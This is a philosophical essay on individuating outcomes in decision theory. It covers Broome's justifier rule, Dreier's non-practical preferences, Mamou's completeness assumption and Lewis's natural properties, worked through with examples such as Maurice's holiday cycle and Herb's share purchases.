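Decision theory is supposed to identify irrational preferences, but Broome's rule requires a notion of rational preference before anyone can apply the axioms. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2009 that it is hard to find independent grounds for that notion. Deriving it from the axioms would be circular, because nobody can apply them until the outcomes are settled. Broome bases it on goodness instead, which avoids the circularity but requires a theory of what is good.

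Baccelli and Mongin think the phrase "makes it rational" is ambiguous. In a thin sense, people are rational if their choices fit their beliefs and desires, whatever those are. In a thick sense, the beliefs and desires must themselves be justifiable. Sen's cake eater, who politely leaves the largest piece, is rational in the thin sense because her choices fit a wish to be polite. To show that she is also rational in the thick sense, one has to ask whether politeness was appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps even what justifies politeness as an institution.

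Baccelli and Mongin prefer the thin sense, because decision theorists mostly study coherence. They would rewrite the rule so that a difference between outcomes counts if the choice would be rational given some preference we can suppose the agent has about it. But we can suppose that Herb prefers Fiat against Renault to Fiat against Volkswagen, which makes his choices rational too. So the thin rule wouldn't solve the emptiness problem, though a moderate Humean could accept it. The thick rule can exclude Herb's distinction, but only by judging what he wants. Bermúdez takes Broome to mean the thick sense, and the argument against moderate Humeanism depends on it.

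The philosopher Richard Bradley rejects the rule because norms other than rationality can determine the preferences it relies on. Manners may be one such norm, since a guest who takes the largest piece of cake may be rude without being irrational. A good reason to distinguish two outcomes therefore needn't be a requirement of rationality.

Broome's later work makes the wording of the rule harder to defend. In *Publications to 5 July 2023*, Broome (2023) writes that whether people are rational depends only on their minds, whereas what they ought to do can depend on other facts. Suppose two women are in the position of Sen's tea drinker, who stays away after her host offers her cocaine. They have the same beliefs and feelings, but one host has cocaine at home and the other was joking. If a justifier must be a real difference in goodness, only the first woman has one, so she would be rational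 and the second irrational, although their minds are alike.

One repair is to judge a preference by what the person believes about the outcomes. Both women's preferences would then be justified, but so would Herb's if he sincerely believes that it is worse to own Fiat after refusing Volkswagen. Broome could instead excuse mistakes about facts, such as what the host keeps at home, but not mistakes about what is good. That would separate the women from Herb, but the verdict on Herb would again depend on a theory of what is good.

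### Reasons that did not move the chooser

A difference may justify a preference without being the reason for anyone's choice. Dreier objects that an interpreter can always make choices look rational by adding an unusual preference. But the person may not have that preference, in which case "it might be a real violation". If the cake eater took the smaller piece without thinking of manners, politeness would justify her choices without explaining them.

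How much this damages Broome's rule depends on what the interpreter knows. If Maurice didn't mind being a coward and chose mountaineering over home on a whim, cowardice would still be a justifier, so the rule would still separate his two "home" outcomes. His choices would fit the usual ranking, with one "home" at the top and the other at the bottom, but he would be indifferent between the two. An interpreter who knew all his preferences would therefore still find him inconsistent, but one who saw only his choices wouldn't, because no menu can offer both kinds of staying at home. So Broome's rule can show that a preference would be reasonable, but we need other evidence that the person has it.

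Baccelli and Mongin give justifiers a smaller role, as a guide to charitable guesses about how people see their options. When it's impractical to ask people, an interpreter may assume they have whatever attitude would make sense of their choices. This works well for the woman who declines tea when cocaine is also offered, because the cocaine is an obvious reason to stay away. It works less well for the Allais choices, where regret is only one of several possible explanations and the person may never have thought of the outcomes as the theorist does.

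Baccelli and Mongin also complain that rules like Broome's do nothing to repair incomplete redescriptions, such as the one of Allais's choices that leaves out some regrets. Broome's rule helps more than they say, because it requires a distinction wherever there is a justifier. A theorist who counts one regret must therefore count any others that make an outcome worse. But the rule doesn't resolve their complaint that the sure-thing principle then holds only vacuously.

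### Overruling the chooser

Filipović argues that any limit imposed from outside the person's own concerns needs a further normative theory. If Herb cares about a difference that the rule excludes, the rule makes his preference irrational. The axioms don't imply that it is irrational, because they only relate preferences to one another. Broome would agree, since he wants to show that consistency isn't enough. The objection is therefore a problem for people who hoped to keep rationality purely a matter of consistency, and Broome still has to supply the further theory.

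Under that theory, which preferences count as rational would probably vary from place to place. Whether it is cowardly to refuse a climb depends partly on what the people around Maurice regard as cowardly, and on how much cowardice matters. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, and one could be rational among mountaineers while the other was irrational among people who consider mountaineering reckless. Transitivity would still apply everywhere, but which preferences it ruled out would depend on local judgements.

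Filipović thinks Broome's proposal also makes transitivity less convincing, because it's less obvious that preferences should be transitive when this means transitive under the correct description of the outcomes. This objection is weaker than it looks, because transitivity always depended on deciding when two outcomes are the same. Broome adds that the chooser can be wrong about whether they are.

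A person who is wrong by Broome's standard may have little reason to care. Filipović asks what Maurice gains by ignoring the prospect of feeling silly if that feeling matters to him. Maurice gains nothing by his own measure, and he may have a worse holiday. Broome holds that the transitivity of "better than" is a matter of logic, so anyone whose preferences follow what is better will have transitive preferences. Filipović replies that logic usually governs what we should believe, and that Broome still has to explain why it should govern what Maurice chooses. Broome's answer will persuade Maurice if he wants his preferences to follow what is good, but not if he only wants to avoid feeling silly.

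In practice, anyone who applies the rule needs a list of the kinds of difference that may matter, because judging every pair of outcomes separately would take too long. If a shop offers 20 products two at a time, each product appears in 19 pairs, which gives 171 comparisons between versions of each product and 3,420 in all. A list could include cowardice, bad manners and what a menu reveals about a host, and leave out the order in which a broker mentions shares. Whoever writes it also has to decide whether to include silliness, regret and shame.

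They also need the authority to overrule people who care about something that isn't on the list. Suppose a travel agent decides that feeling silly is not a justifier. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic, and the rule doesn't identify which one is the mistake, so she is in the same position as the assistant that ordered the dessert guest's fruit. Depending on which preference she ignores, she should book him a week at home, a trip to Rome or a mountaineering trip, which frightens him.

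## Individuation by what matters to the chooser

Broome's rule can override people's own views about what makes their holidays better or worse. Several philosophers have tried to limit redescription without doing this, by basing which outcomes differ on each person's own concerns. Economists often describe outcomes as bundles of goods, which can leave those concerns out. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, this allows you to prefer an apple to a banana but not to care what is left for anyone else. The polite dessert guest does care, so a utility function over fruit misrepresents what the guest values.

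### Preferences that nobody can act on

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier asks what utility would have to mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality, and hopes for an answer that suits a Humean. He would let Maurice split "home" in two, but only if Maurice also has the other preferences that the split commits him to. Some of these are non-practical preferences, meaning preferences between outcomes that no single choice could offer. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering. But he can still imagine a week at home after turning down Rome, and ask himself whether he would like it better than a week of climbing.

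The test starts from the proposed ranking:

home, not a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, a coward.

Four outcomes make six pairs, and transitivity settles which member of each pair Maurice must prefer.

| Pair | Can one menu contain both? | Maurice must prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Home, not a coward / Rome | Yes | Home, not a coward |
| Rome / mountaineering | Yes | Rome |
| Mountaineering / home, a coward | Yes | Mountaineering |
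| Rome / home, a coward | Yes, if it also contains mountaineering | Rome |
| Home, not a coward / mountaineering | No | Home, not a coward |
| Home, not a coward / home, a coward | No | Home, not a coward |

The first three rows are the choices that formed the cycle. To check the fifth, an interviewer could ask Maurice whether he would rather stay at home than climb if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he would, that preference fits the ranking. If he would still rather climb, the split hasn't helped, because his preferences among the finer outcomes run in a circle too:

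home, not a coward ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, not a coward.

Of the eight possible patterns of strict preference in the last three rows, only one is compatible with the first three rows. Transitivity therefore still rules out the other seven, even though Maurice was free to split "home". Dreier adds, in a passage Mamou quotes, that if Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed but didn't care what the alternative was, "after all his preferences are irrational".

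The test is easier to pass when outcomes are distinguished more finely. If every outcome carries a label for its menu, Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes, and 90 strict rankings of them fit what he chose. His choices therefore leave all his non-practical preferences open. An interviewer who wants a demanding test should also ask whether it matters to Maurice which trip he turned down for Rome, and treat the two Rome outcomes as one if it doesn't.

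Filipović accepts that people can know their non-practical preferences. Savage's theory already relies on similar preferences, since it requires preferences between "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome in every state. An example would be a picnic that is sunny even if it rains, which nobody can choose either.

Filipović objects that Herb passes too. Once Herb has split "Fiat", transitivity requires him to prefer "Fiat against Renault" to Volkswagen. He plausibly does, because he dislikes Fiat only when Volkswagen is the alternative. The other non-practical preferences are just as easy to attribute to him, and even if they weren't, one could imagine an investor who had them. Adding such preferences would make any other cycle consistent with transitivity too. Filipović complains that these additions don't explain why Herb's choices are rational, and that they leave his practical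 preferences as circular as before.

Dreier could reply that an action is rational if the preferences behind it are, and that whether they are rational depends on the person's other preferences. This reply is consistent, but Dreier would be conceding most of what Broome wanted. It implies that no pattern of choices is irrational in itself, and that one can criticise Herb only if he lacks some further preference that he will never act on.

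### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou argues that the test also gives the wrong results for people unlike Herb. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. (She is very sensitive to an old rivalry between Italy and her own country.) Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing suggests that she prefers "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. Mamou concludes that rationality doesn't require this preference.

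Mauricette is a problem only if the interpreter splits the wrong outcome. What changes with the alternative, for her, is Rome:

Rome, not homesick ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome, homesick.

This ranking fits all three choices. It also requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to home, which is likely in someone who loves the city. So she passes if the interviewer asks about the distinction she actually draws. The two rankings lead to different predictions if a travel agent offers all three holidays at once. Maurice should go to Rome, but Mauricette should go mountaineering, because having the option to stay at home would make her homesick in Rome.

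Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also happens to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. She loves skiing, but not as much as the relief of having escaped homesickness in Rome. She therefore has the preference that was supposed to justify Maurice, but the relation between Rome and home is what drives her cycle. Mamou takes this to show that the preference isn't sufficient either. A Humean can accept that Alanis is rational, because her preferences are consistent. But her case shows that an interpreter can't tell from one suitable answer which distinction explains a person's choices.

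Mamou allows that Dreier could require people to pass every comparison of this kind, but thinks this would demand too much of them. The number of comparisons supports him. If a shop offers 20 products two at a time, and each outcome is described by the product chosen and the one rejected, there are 380 outcomes and 71,820 pairs of outcomes that no customer could ever choose between. Mamou also thinks it unfair to make Maurice prove his consistency by reporting preferences about impossible choices. An interviewer would do better to ask Maurice what he minds about staying at home.

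### Properties and actual preferences

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that people fundamentally care about the properties of outcomes. Mamou illustrates this with John, who wants to go to the cinema tonight although it would disappoint his mother. An evening at the cinema has one property that John wants and another that he doesn't. Thoma (2021) reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that, according to Pettit, people's attitudes to such properties fully explain their attitudes to detailed outcomes.

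Lara Buchak's 2013 classification, which Baccelli and Mongin use, contains Broome's rule about justifiers and two rules based on the chooser:

- Individuation by actual preferences, which Buchak draws from Dreier: two outcomes are different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other.
- Individuation by properties, which Buchak draws from Pettit: two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the person desires or is averse to.

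Both rules let Maurice split "home" by whether he is being a coward, because he is averse to being one and prefers a week at home without cowardice. They also let him split it by whether he feels silly, because he dislikes that feeling. Broome's rule left this second split unclear. But Herb hates buying Fiat in preference to Volkswagen, so if being bought in preference to Volkswagen counts as a property of the purchase, he may split "Fiat".

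Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the two rules really differ. The properties a person desires are the reasons for their preferences, so a theorist who looks for the preferences must guess at the properties and should arrive at the same description. If Sen's tea drinker prefers tea when the host offers only tea to tea when the host also offers cocaine, it is because she dislikes being shocked.

The rules give different results when desirable and undesirable properties balance. Suppose John is indifferent between spending the evening at the cinema, which would disappoint his mother, and spending it at home, which would keep her content. The rule about actual preferences counts these as one outcome, while the rule about properties counts them as two. Merging them does no harm tonight, but next week his mother will be away, and only an interpreter who knows which properties John was weighing can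 predict that he will go to the cinema.

The rule about actual preferences also works only for people whose indifference is transitive, and transitivity is part of what the axioms are meant to test. Someone who can't taste one extra grain of sugar is indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next one with a grain more, but may prefer the first cup to the five-hundredth. The rule counts each neighbouring pair as the same outcome, so the first and five-hundredth cups are also the same outcome, but it counts them as different because the person prefers one.

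Properties also allow a shorter description of a person's preferences. Five properties that an outcome either has or lacks produce 32 possible outcomes and 496 pairs. If the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its properties, an interpreter needs only five numbers to rank all 32 outcomes. Values don't always add up this way, but some regularity of this kind makes it possible to predict new choices.

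Still, Baccelli and Mongin would choose actual preferences if they had to pick one of Buchak's three rules. Pettit concluded that decision theory needs to be combined with folk psychology, our everyday understanding of why people do things. Mamou finds this unconvincing and would combine decision theory with a normative theory instead.

### Assuming that the description is complete

Mamou's own proposal begins with an assumption he finds throughout decision theory, that the description of a decision should include every consequence, state and option the person cares about when choosing. Filipović calls this the assumption of maximal relevance. It goes back to Savage, who required a description of the states to leave out nothing relevant. If someone choosing between an Italian restaurant and an evening at home cares about tiramisu, the states must include whether the restaurant serves it.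 Textbook descriptions of bets on the colour of a ball that list only sums of money rely on the assumption that nobody enjoys the colours themselves.

Mamou gives two arguments for the assumption. First, advice based on a description is worthless if the description omits something the person cares about. Second, if descriptions needn't be complete, people could always blame an inconsistency on the description rather than on their reasoning.

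A complete description of an outcome can include details that don't affect the choice. If a person likes a warm room but the room is equally warm whichever ball they draw, mentioning the temperature is harmless, and decision theory will show that it makes no difference. But the theory can't show that the person also cares about something missing from the decision table, because its axioms only compare the preferences it has been given.

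On this view, Maurice may offer a description with one "home" or with two, but he can't maintain that both are complete. He is irrational if the first contains everything he cares about, but not if the second does. Determining which one does requires a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop. Mamou keeps this theory apart from decision theory so that one can tell a bad decision from a bad description. He also expects it to need a concept of caring about something, in addition to belief and desire.

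The best-known experiment on framing shows what such a theory would have to decide. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the programmes were described by deaths, most preferred the gamble to a programme under which 400 people would die. These choices are inconsistent if people care only about how many live and die. Mamou points out that calling them inconsistent also assumes that "saved" and "not die" are equivalent for these people. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, distinguishes whether people recognise that two descriptions are equivalent from whether the things described are the same. A person who hasn't worked out that 400 deaths leave 200 survivors has missed an equivalence, which is different from caring about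 the wording.

One might hope to avoid the issue with a theory that accepts coarse and fine descriptions together. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people have preferences between propositions, and the desirability of a coarse proposition is an average over the finer ones it covers:

Des(home) = P(not a coward | home) · Des(home, not a coward) + P(coward | home) · Des(home, a coward).

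Suppose Maurice assigns a desirability of 4 to staying home without cowardice, 3 to Rome, 2 to mountaineering and 1 to staying home with cowardice. When the alternative is Rome, staying home is certainly not cowardly, so "home" is worth 4 and ranks above Rome. When the alternative is mountaineering, staying home is certainly cowardly, so "home" is worth 1 and ranks below mountaineering. If he doesn't yet know which trip he will be offered and thinks both equally likely, "home" is worth 2.5. Its rank can therefore change without any change in what Maurice ultimately values. But "Fiat" can likewise be worth 4 next to Renault and 1 next to Volkswagen. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's framework needs a theory of representation as much as Savage's does.

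Filipović applies the assumption of completeness to Herb. Herb cares whether the broker offers Fiat alongside Renault or alongside Volkswagen, so a complete description of his decision treats these as two different Fiat outcomes. A theory of representation could forbid this distinction, but only by leaving out something Herb cares about. The theory would then be limiting the redescriptions, and the assumption of completeness would contribute nothing.

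### When the same interests split the outcomes and rank them

Filipović thinks all proposals of this kind share a fault, which he calls double evaluation. In decision theory, people already rank outcomes by their own interests. If they also use those interests to decide what counts as an outcome, the second evaluation will almost always match the first. If option A appears in two places in someone's ranking, they probably have some reason for this, and the same reason entitles them to replace A with "A ranked higher" and "A ranked lower".

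An obvious fix is to ban characteristics that consist only in what else was on offer, such as "offered next to Volkswagen". Filipović answers with another version of Herb, who thinks shares in Italian carmakers will do worse than shares in German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This Herb appeals to history rather than to the other options, but Filipović thinks he could still count "Fiat" as more than one outcome.

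The new version is less of a problem for Humeans than the old one. If Fiat will earn less than Volkswagen, it will do so whether or not the broker mentions Volkswagen. Herb's belief is therefore a reason to rank Fiat below Volkswagen, but not to treat Fiat as a different outcome when Volkswagen is mentioned. If he also believes that Volkswagen will earn less than Renault, and Renault less than Fiat, his beliefs contradict one another. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement, so a Humean can criticise this Herb for his beliefs. The original Herb is harder to criticise because a feeling about pairs of shares sets him apart.

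Internal limits do rule out some people's choices. Imagine an investor who always buys whichever share the broker mentions last. By changing the order, the broker can lead him round the same cycle as Herb. When someone points this out, he is embarrassed, because he doesn't care about the order and wishes he hadn't followed it. He has no preference between Fiat mentioned first and Fiat mentioned last, no desire or aversion that separates them, and no reason to list them separately in a complete description. His choices are therefore inconsistent under every proposal in this section. So a Humean who uses double evaluation can still identify slips and oversights, and needn't accept every pattern of choice from every person, but has almost no grounds for criticising someone who understands what they are doing and stands by it.

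### Principles that link different menus

The contraction property is one version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing options a person doesn't choose shouldn't change what they do choose. Moral beliefs can lead people to violate it. Suppose a businesswoman thinks it permissible to open a factory with poor working conditions if the only alternative is no factory, since the workers would still gain, but wrong to open it if she could open one with better conditions. If she is unwilling to pay for the better factory, she will open the one with poor conditions when it is the only one possible, but she will open no factory when she could open either.

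She clearly cares whether a factory is permissible. If the description of outcomes includes this distinction, she no longer violates the principle, but only because the principle no longer links her choices from the two menus. The distinction also makes it harder to combine people's preferences. Her business partner may think the poor factory permissible even when a better one is possible. He can rank that outcome, but her principles rule it out, so they have no common list of outcomes to vote on.

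Philosophers who work on this problem want an account of outcomes that keeps the axioms plausible, makes it possible to violate them, and suits the different uses of decision theory. Letting the chooser decide which differences matter does well at keeping the axioms plausible, since Maurice and the businesswoman both count as reasonable, but it allows few violations. It is more suitable for an adviser who wants to help one person than for a committee that has to compare several.

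Fumagalli (2020), in *On the Individuation of Choice Options*, is more optimistic about redescription. He responds to the worries that it makes decision theory trivial, unfalsifiable, too demanding for theorists and incoherent. Filipović sees little difference between Fumagalli's answers about rationality and those of Broome or Mamou. The worry about falsifiability does seem answerable if interpreters state the chooser's concerns before the choice. An interpreter who says in advance that Maurice minds cowardice and nothing else about the menu can turn out to be wrong, which isn't possible if the interpreter finds a suitable concern only after Maurice chooses.

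### Evidence that a person draws a distinction

The simplest way to find out whether people distinguish two outcomes is to ask them, as Dreier suggests. Baccelli and Mongin note that this involves two questions: whether the person can tell the outcomes apart as the theorist does, and whether they rank them as the theorist supposes. Sen's cake eater might know what politeness recommends and ignore it. Asking should settle that, but someone who says they would regret losing Allais's gamble may still not regard "nothing with regret" as a separate outcome. Baccelli and Mongin expect experiments to do no better than asking.

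They may be too pessimistic. *Attitudes toward risk are complicated* presents experimental evidence that people can like or dislike taking a risk conditional on only some of its possible outcomes. For example, someone might mind having gambled only if they lose. An experiment that can detect this distinguishes outcomes more finely than by sums of money.

People may not even have such detailed preferences. Thoma imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate says she chose tea because she wanted to stay calm for an important meeting, although she prefers the taste of coffee. To fit both mornings into one ranking, he would have to describe outcomes by taste, caffeine and meetings, and probably also by how much tea is left and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker who is present. Thoma argues that people often have no attitudes to outcomes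 described in this much detail. They weigh a few simpler desires, which may produce a choice without producing a preference between such outcomes. If so, an interviewer who asks Maurice about his non-practical preferences may be prompting him to form them. Thoma prefers to treat the preferences in such models as summaries of choices, but this approach cannot cover non-practical preferences, because they concern choices that are impossible to make.

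Simple desires are easier to check, because they affect other choices. If Maurice minds being a coward, he should also be reluctant to back away from a high diving board or keep quiet when a colleague is bullied. If he backs away cheerfully every time, a dislike of cowardice probably doesn't explain his holiday choices. Herb's hatred of buying Fiat over Volkswagen affects only the choice it is supposed to explain, so an interpreter has no independent evidence for it.

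People also reveal what they care about by what they will give up for it. Thoma's flatmate can tell that she isn't indifferent between the drinks, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the one she wanted. One could test Herb by charging him to choose which list the broker shows him. Suppose he would buy Volkswagen from a list of Fiat and Volkswagen, and Fiat from a list of Fiat and Renault. If he expects equal returns from the two purchases and pays €20 for the second list, he wants something besides a high return. If he wouldn't pay a cent, he probably doesn't prefer buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault to buying Volkswagen, and Dreier's test requires that preference.

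A choice between menus can thus provide evidence about preferences that no single menu could reveal, although making that choice may change the outcomes. Maurice could ask his travel agent to offer him only home and Rome, but if he did this to avoid the mountains, he might feel like a coward anyway. His reaction to news would be a better test. If the agent cancels the climb before Maurice answers and offers Rome instead, his relief or disappointment is evidence of whether he prefers a week at home without cowardice to mountaineering. None of these tests reveals where a concern came from. Herb might pay the €20 because he has always felt this way about Fiat, or because the broker has spent a month telling him that only fools turn down Volkswagen for it.

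## Natural properties as limits on what can be desired

If Herb pays €20 to see the broker's other list, an interpreter still has to work out why. He may want never to hold Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, but the payment fits equally well if he wants this only on weekdays, or only until he turns fifty. Most of us would ignore these stranger wishes without thinking about it. The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain why we are right to ignore them. His explanation suggests that some distinctions may be too artificial for anyone's desires to depend on, which would put another limit on redescription.

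### Natural and gerrymandered properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. The Eiffel Tower and a shoe, for example, share the property of belonging to the class that contains just those two things. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, even if they are perfect duplicates. If all properties had the same status, sharing one would be no sign that two things were alike.

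Lewis therefore gives a special status to a minority of properties, which he calls natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties help determine what things can cause. The rest are gerrymandered to some degree, like an electoral district drawn to include particular voters. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast being negatively charged with being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Another example is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain time, or blue and not observed before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, philosophers who use this notion consider the difference objective, so green would still be more natural than grue if people had different interests, or if there were no people.

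Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, the most basic ones. If adjacency and electric charge are perfectly natural, for example, being next to something charged is more natural than being next to an uncharged thing that is next to something charged. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, suggests a toy measure that counts connectives such as "and" and "not" in the shortest definition, so a higher score means a less natural property. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0 and having both scores 1.

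### Why evidence and choices don't settle what people want

Lewis needed natural properties to explain how anyone's states of mind can be about one thing and not another. Suppose an interpreter knows all of a person's evidence and behaviour, and wants to work out their beliefs and desires. The main requirement is that these beliefs and desires fit the behaviour, so that what the person does is a good way to get what they want, given what they believe.

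Fit with behavior can't settle what someone wants, because a strange belief can compensate for a strange desire. Suppose a woman was born on a Monday and always wears a seat belt. She probably wants a long life and believes that seat belts prolong it. But Lewis describes a gerrymandered desire: a long life for anyone not born on a Monday and, for anyone who was, a life lasting an even number of weeks. She would also wear a seat belt if she had that desire and believed that doing so would make her life last an even number of weeks.

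Lewis argues for this in general by grouping possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Two worlds belong to the same group if the person receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both, even if the worlds differ greatly in what the person never observes. The person's choices depend only on the total probability of each group and the average value of the worlds in it. As long as that total and average stay the same, an interpreter can rearrange probabilities and values inside a group and still fit the person's behavior equally well.

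*Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott, 2021) illustrates this with numbers for Typikarl, an imaginary man whose beliefs, desires and choices work in a perfectly typical way. To make the numbers concrete, suppose Typikarl can send money to a distant charity and will never learn what it achieved. All his evidence and behaviour are the same in three worlds where he sends it. The table shows two pairs of beliefs and desires he might have.

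| | Money does little good | Money does some good | Money does much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| First pair: value | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Second pair: probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second pair: value | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In each pair the probabilities add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for worlds in which he keeps the money. The expected value of sending it is the same:

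(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7

(0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 7

With the first pair, Typikarl wants his money to do good and thinks it will most likely do a lot. With the second, he is sure it won't do much good, the result he would like least. In both cases, he sends the money if keeping it is worth less than 7. Waiting for him to learn more doesn't help, because any evidence he could receive rules out either all three worlds or none of them.

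An interpreter who could study Typikarl's beliefs separately from his desires might do better. Combining the first pair's probabilities with the second pair's values gives an expected value of 6, and combining the second pair's probabilities with the first pair's values gives 4.5. But Elliott describes another pair that this method can't distinguish from the first, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 9, 6 and 3. The expected value is 7 again, though this Typikarl hopes his money will do little good and thinks that is the most likely result.

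Lewis's solution is a principle of charity, under which interpreters should attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the person's life. He thinks charity includes a presumption in favour of eligible contents, meaning beliefs and desires about properties that aren't too unnatural. We should therefore assume that the woman with the seat belt wants a long life. But this presumption can't distinguish the Typikarl who hopes his money does little good from the Typikarl who hopes it does a lot, because both care about the same property. An interpreter needs some other part of charity to choose between them.

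### What representation theorems assume

Elliott accepts both Lewis's conclusion and the theorems that seem to contradict it, such as Savage's. According to these theorems, if preferences satisfy certain axioms, only one set of probabilities fits them, and only one set of utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the theorems start from a ranking of options, whereas an interpreter starts from behaviour and has to work out what the options are and how the person ranks them.

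A person's options depend partly on what they believe they can do. If Typikarl raises his arm at an auction, he may be choosing to bid for a painting, or he may be choosing to greet a friend, unaware that he is bidding. The interpreter can't describe his options without already knowing some of the beliefs that the theorem is supposed to reveal.

Elliott thinks there would be a problem even if the interpreter were given the list of options. Suppose Typikarl has four options and takes the best. To find out how he ranks the worst two, the interpreter needs to know what he would do if only those remained. Lewis's facts concern what Typikarl would do after seeing and hearing different things, and no sequence of sights and sounds would teach him that he will take one of those two options without also teaching him something else.

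The interpreter could instead ask what Typikarl would choose if he really had only two options, but that choice might not reveal what he prefers now. Typikarl would have to believe in the restriction to respond to it. Normally he could also sing a power ballad or dance like a chicken, so to believe that he could do only two things, he would have to revise many of his beliefs about how the world works.

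Savage's theorem also relies on constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. Elliott points out that such acts are more plausible when outcomes are coarse. For example, Maurice might be able to guarantee himself a week at home, but not "home when the alternative is Rome", because the travel agent may offer only mountaineering.

Schwarz thinks the crucial issue is how to individuate acts and outcomes. In his 2012 blog post *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, he notes that if outcomes are sets of possible worlds, two alternative acts can never lead to the same outcome, because the resulting worlds differ in what the person did. He asks whether it would help to assume that the value of an outcome generally doesn't depend on the choices that led to it. Bets might then reveal what people believe. But this assumption requires people to be broadly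 indifferent to those choices, and Maurice is an exception because he minds what he turned down.

### Applying naturalness to outcomes

Lewis's presumption suggests a rule that only sufficiently natural distinctions may split an outcome. This rule extends Lewis's view, because he applies eligibility to the contents of beliefs and desires, not to the outcomes in a decision table. The extension is small, since preferences are about outcomes. It also avoids a difficulty for Lewis. A probability and a value for each world don't show which properties a person desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whereas a decision table lists the distinctions explicitly.

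The naturalness rule seems more acceptable to a moderate Humean than Broome's rule, which forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other without a justifier. The naturalness rule implies only that Herb probably has no such preference, not that it would be wrong for him to have one.

Consider the distinction "offered next to Volkswagen". Suppose Herb dislikes buying any share when he could have had Volkswagen, and this lowers the share's value to him by a fixed amount p. If F, R and V are the values of Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen without this reduction, his choices require

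F > R, R − p > V and V > F − p.

The last two inequalities imply that R > F, which contradicts the first. So this distinction can't remove the cycle if it makes the same difference to every share. Herb must mind turning down Volkswagen more when he buys Fiat than when he buys Renault, and this special treatment of Fiat looks gerrymandered.

The same calculation applies to Maurice. A fixed dislike of turning down the mountains would count against Rome as much as against staying at home, so it can't explain his choices. A dislike of cowardice can, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home, but not to go to Rome. Cowardly acts also resemble each other, since they involve fear and often lead to shame. If naturalness depends on resemblance and causes, cowardice is more natural than Herb's distinction.

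Judging naturalness by definition length may give the opposite result. A definition of cowardice has to include fear, danger and how much danger a person ought to accept, while "Fiat bought when Volkswagen was on offer" refers only to two companies, a purchase and an offer.

Politeness is harder to classify because it covers several rules. The property "took the largest of its kind" applies to the apple that the dessert guest leaves for a friend and to the piece of cake that Sen's cake eater avoids. It doesn't apply to the fruit tray, where another guest takes a pear to avoid taking the last apple. An interpreter could list the rules one by one, but joining them with "or" makes a long and less natural property. A better candidate is "left other people a worse choice", which covers all three cases.

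The rule may fail to exclude Herb, because some philosophers of mind think that particular conscious experiences are perfectly natural. If they are right, "Fiat, with a feeling of disgust" and "Fiat, without it" differ in a very natural respect. Herb may then split "Fiat" if his hatred is a feeling he has while he holds the shares, just as Maurice may split "home" by whether he feels silly.

### How long is the definition of a coward?

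Lewis expected physics to identify the perfectly natural properties. Williams has no idea how anyone would define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microphysics. One could also count some properties from biology or geology as basic, but Williams thinks it would still be unclear how to define artefacts or ethical terms that also describe, such as "cowardly". The philosopher Ted Sider raised the further worry that many ordinary properties have only infinitely long definitions, which would make them all equally natural. A fixed limit on definition length would then either admit both cowardice and Herb's distinction or exclude both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* report that Sider later became more optimistic about finite definitions.

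Measuring length in everyday language would make the definitions shorter, but the result then depends on the language. If "green", "blue" and "observed before 2030" are basic, grue takes four connectives:

(green and observed before 2030) or (blue and not observed before 2030).

A language could instead have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words, where bleen things are blue and observed before 2030, or green and not observed before then. In that language, "green" takes four connectives to define and "grue" takes none. The count also depends on which connectives the language has. "Afraid or ashamed" contains one, but a language with only "and" and "not" needs four to express it, as "not (not afraid and not ashamed)".

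A coined word can also make the tagged score look natural. If "picked" means "what Herb would choose from this menu", the score gives 1 to whatever is picked and 0 to everything else. Williams describes Lewis's response to a similar trick in the philosophy of science, where any physical theory T can be made to look simple by inventing a predicate that means "such that T holds". Lewis measured simplicity only in a language whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. That excludes "picked", but it again requires defining cowardice in terms of physics.

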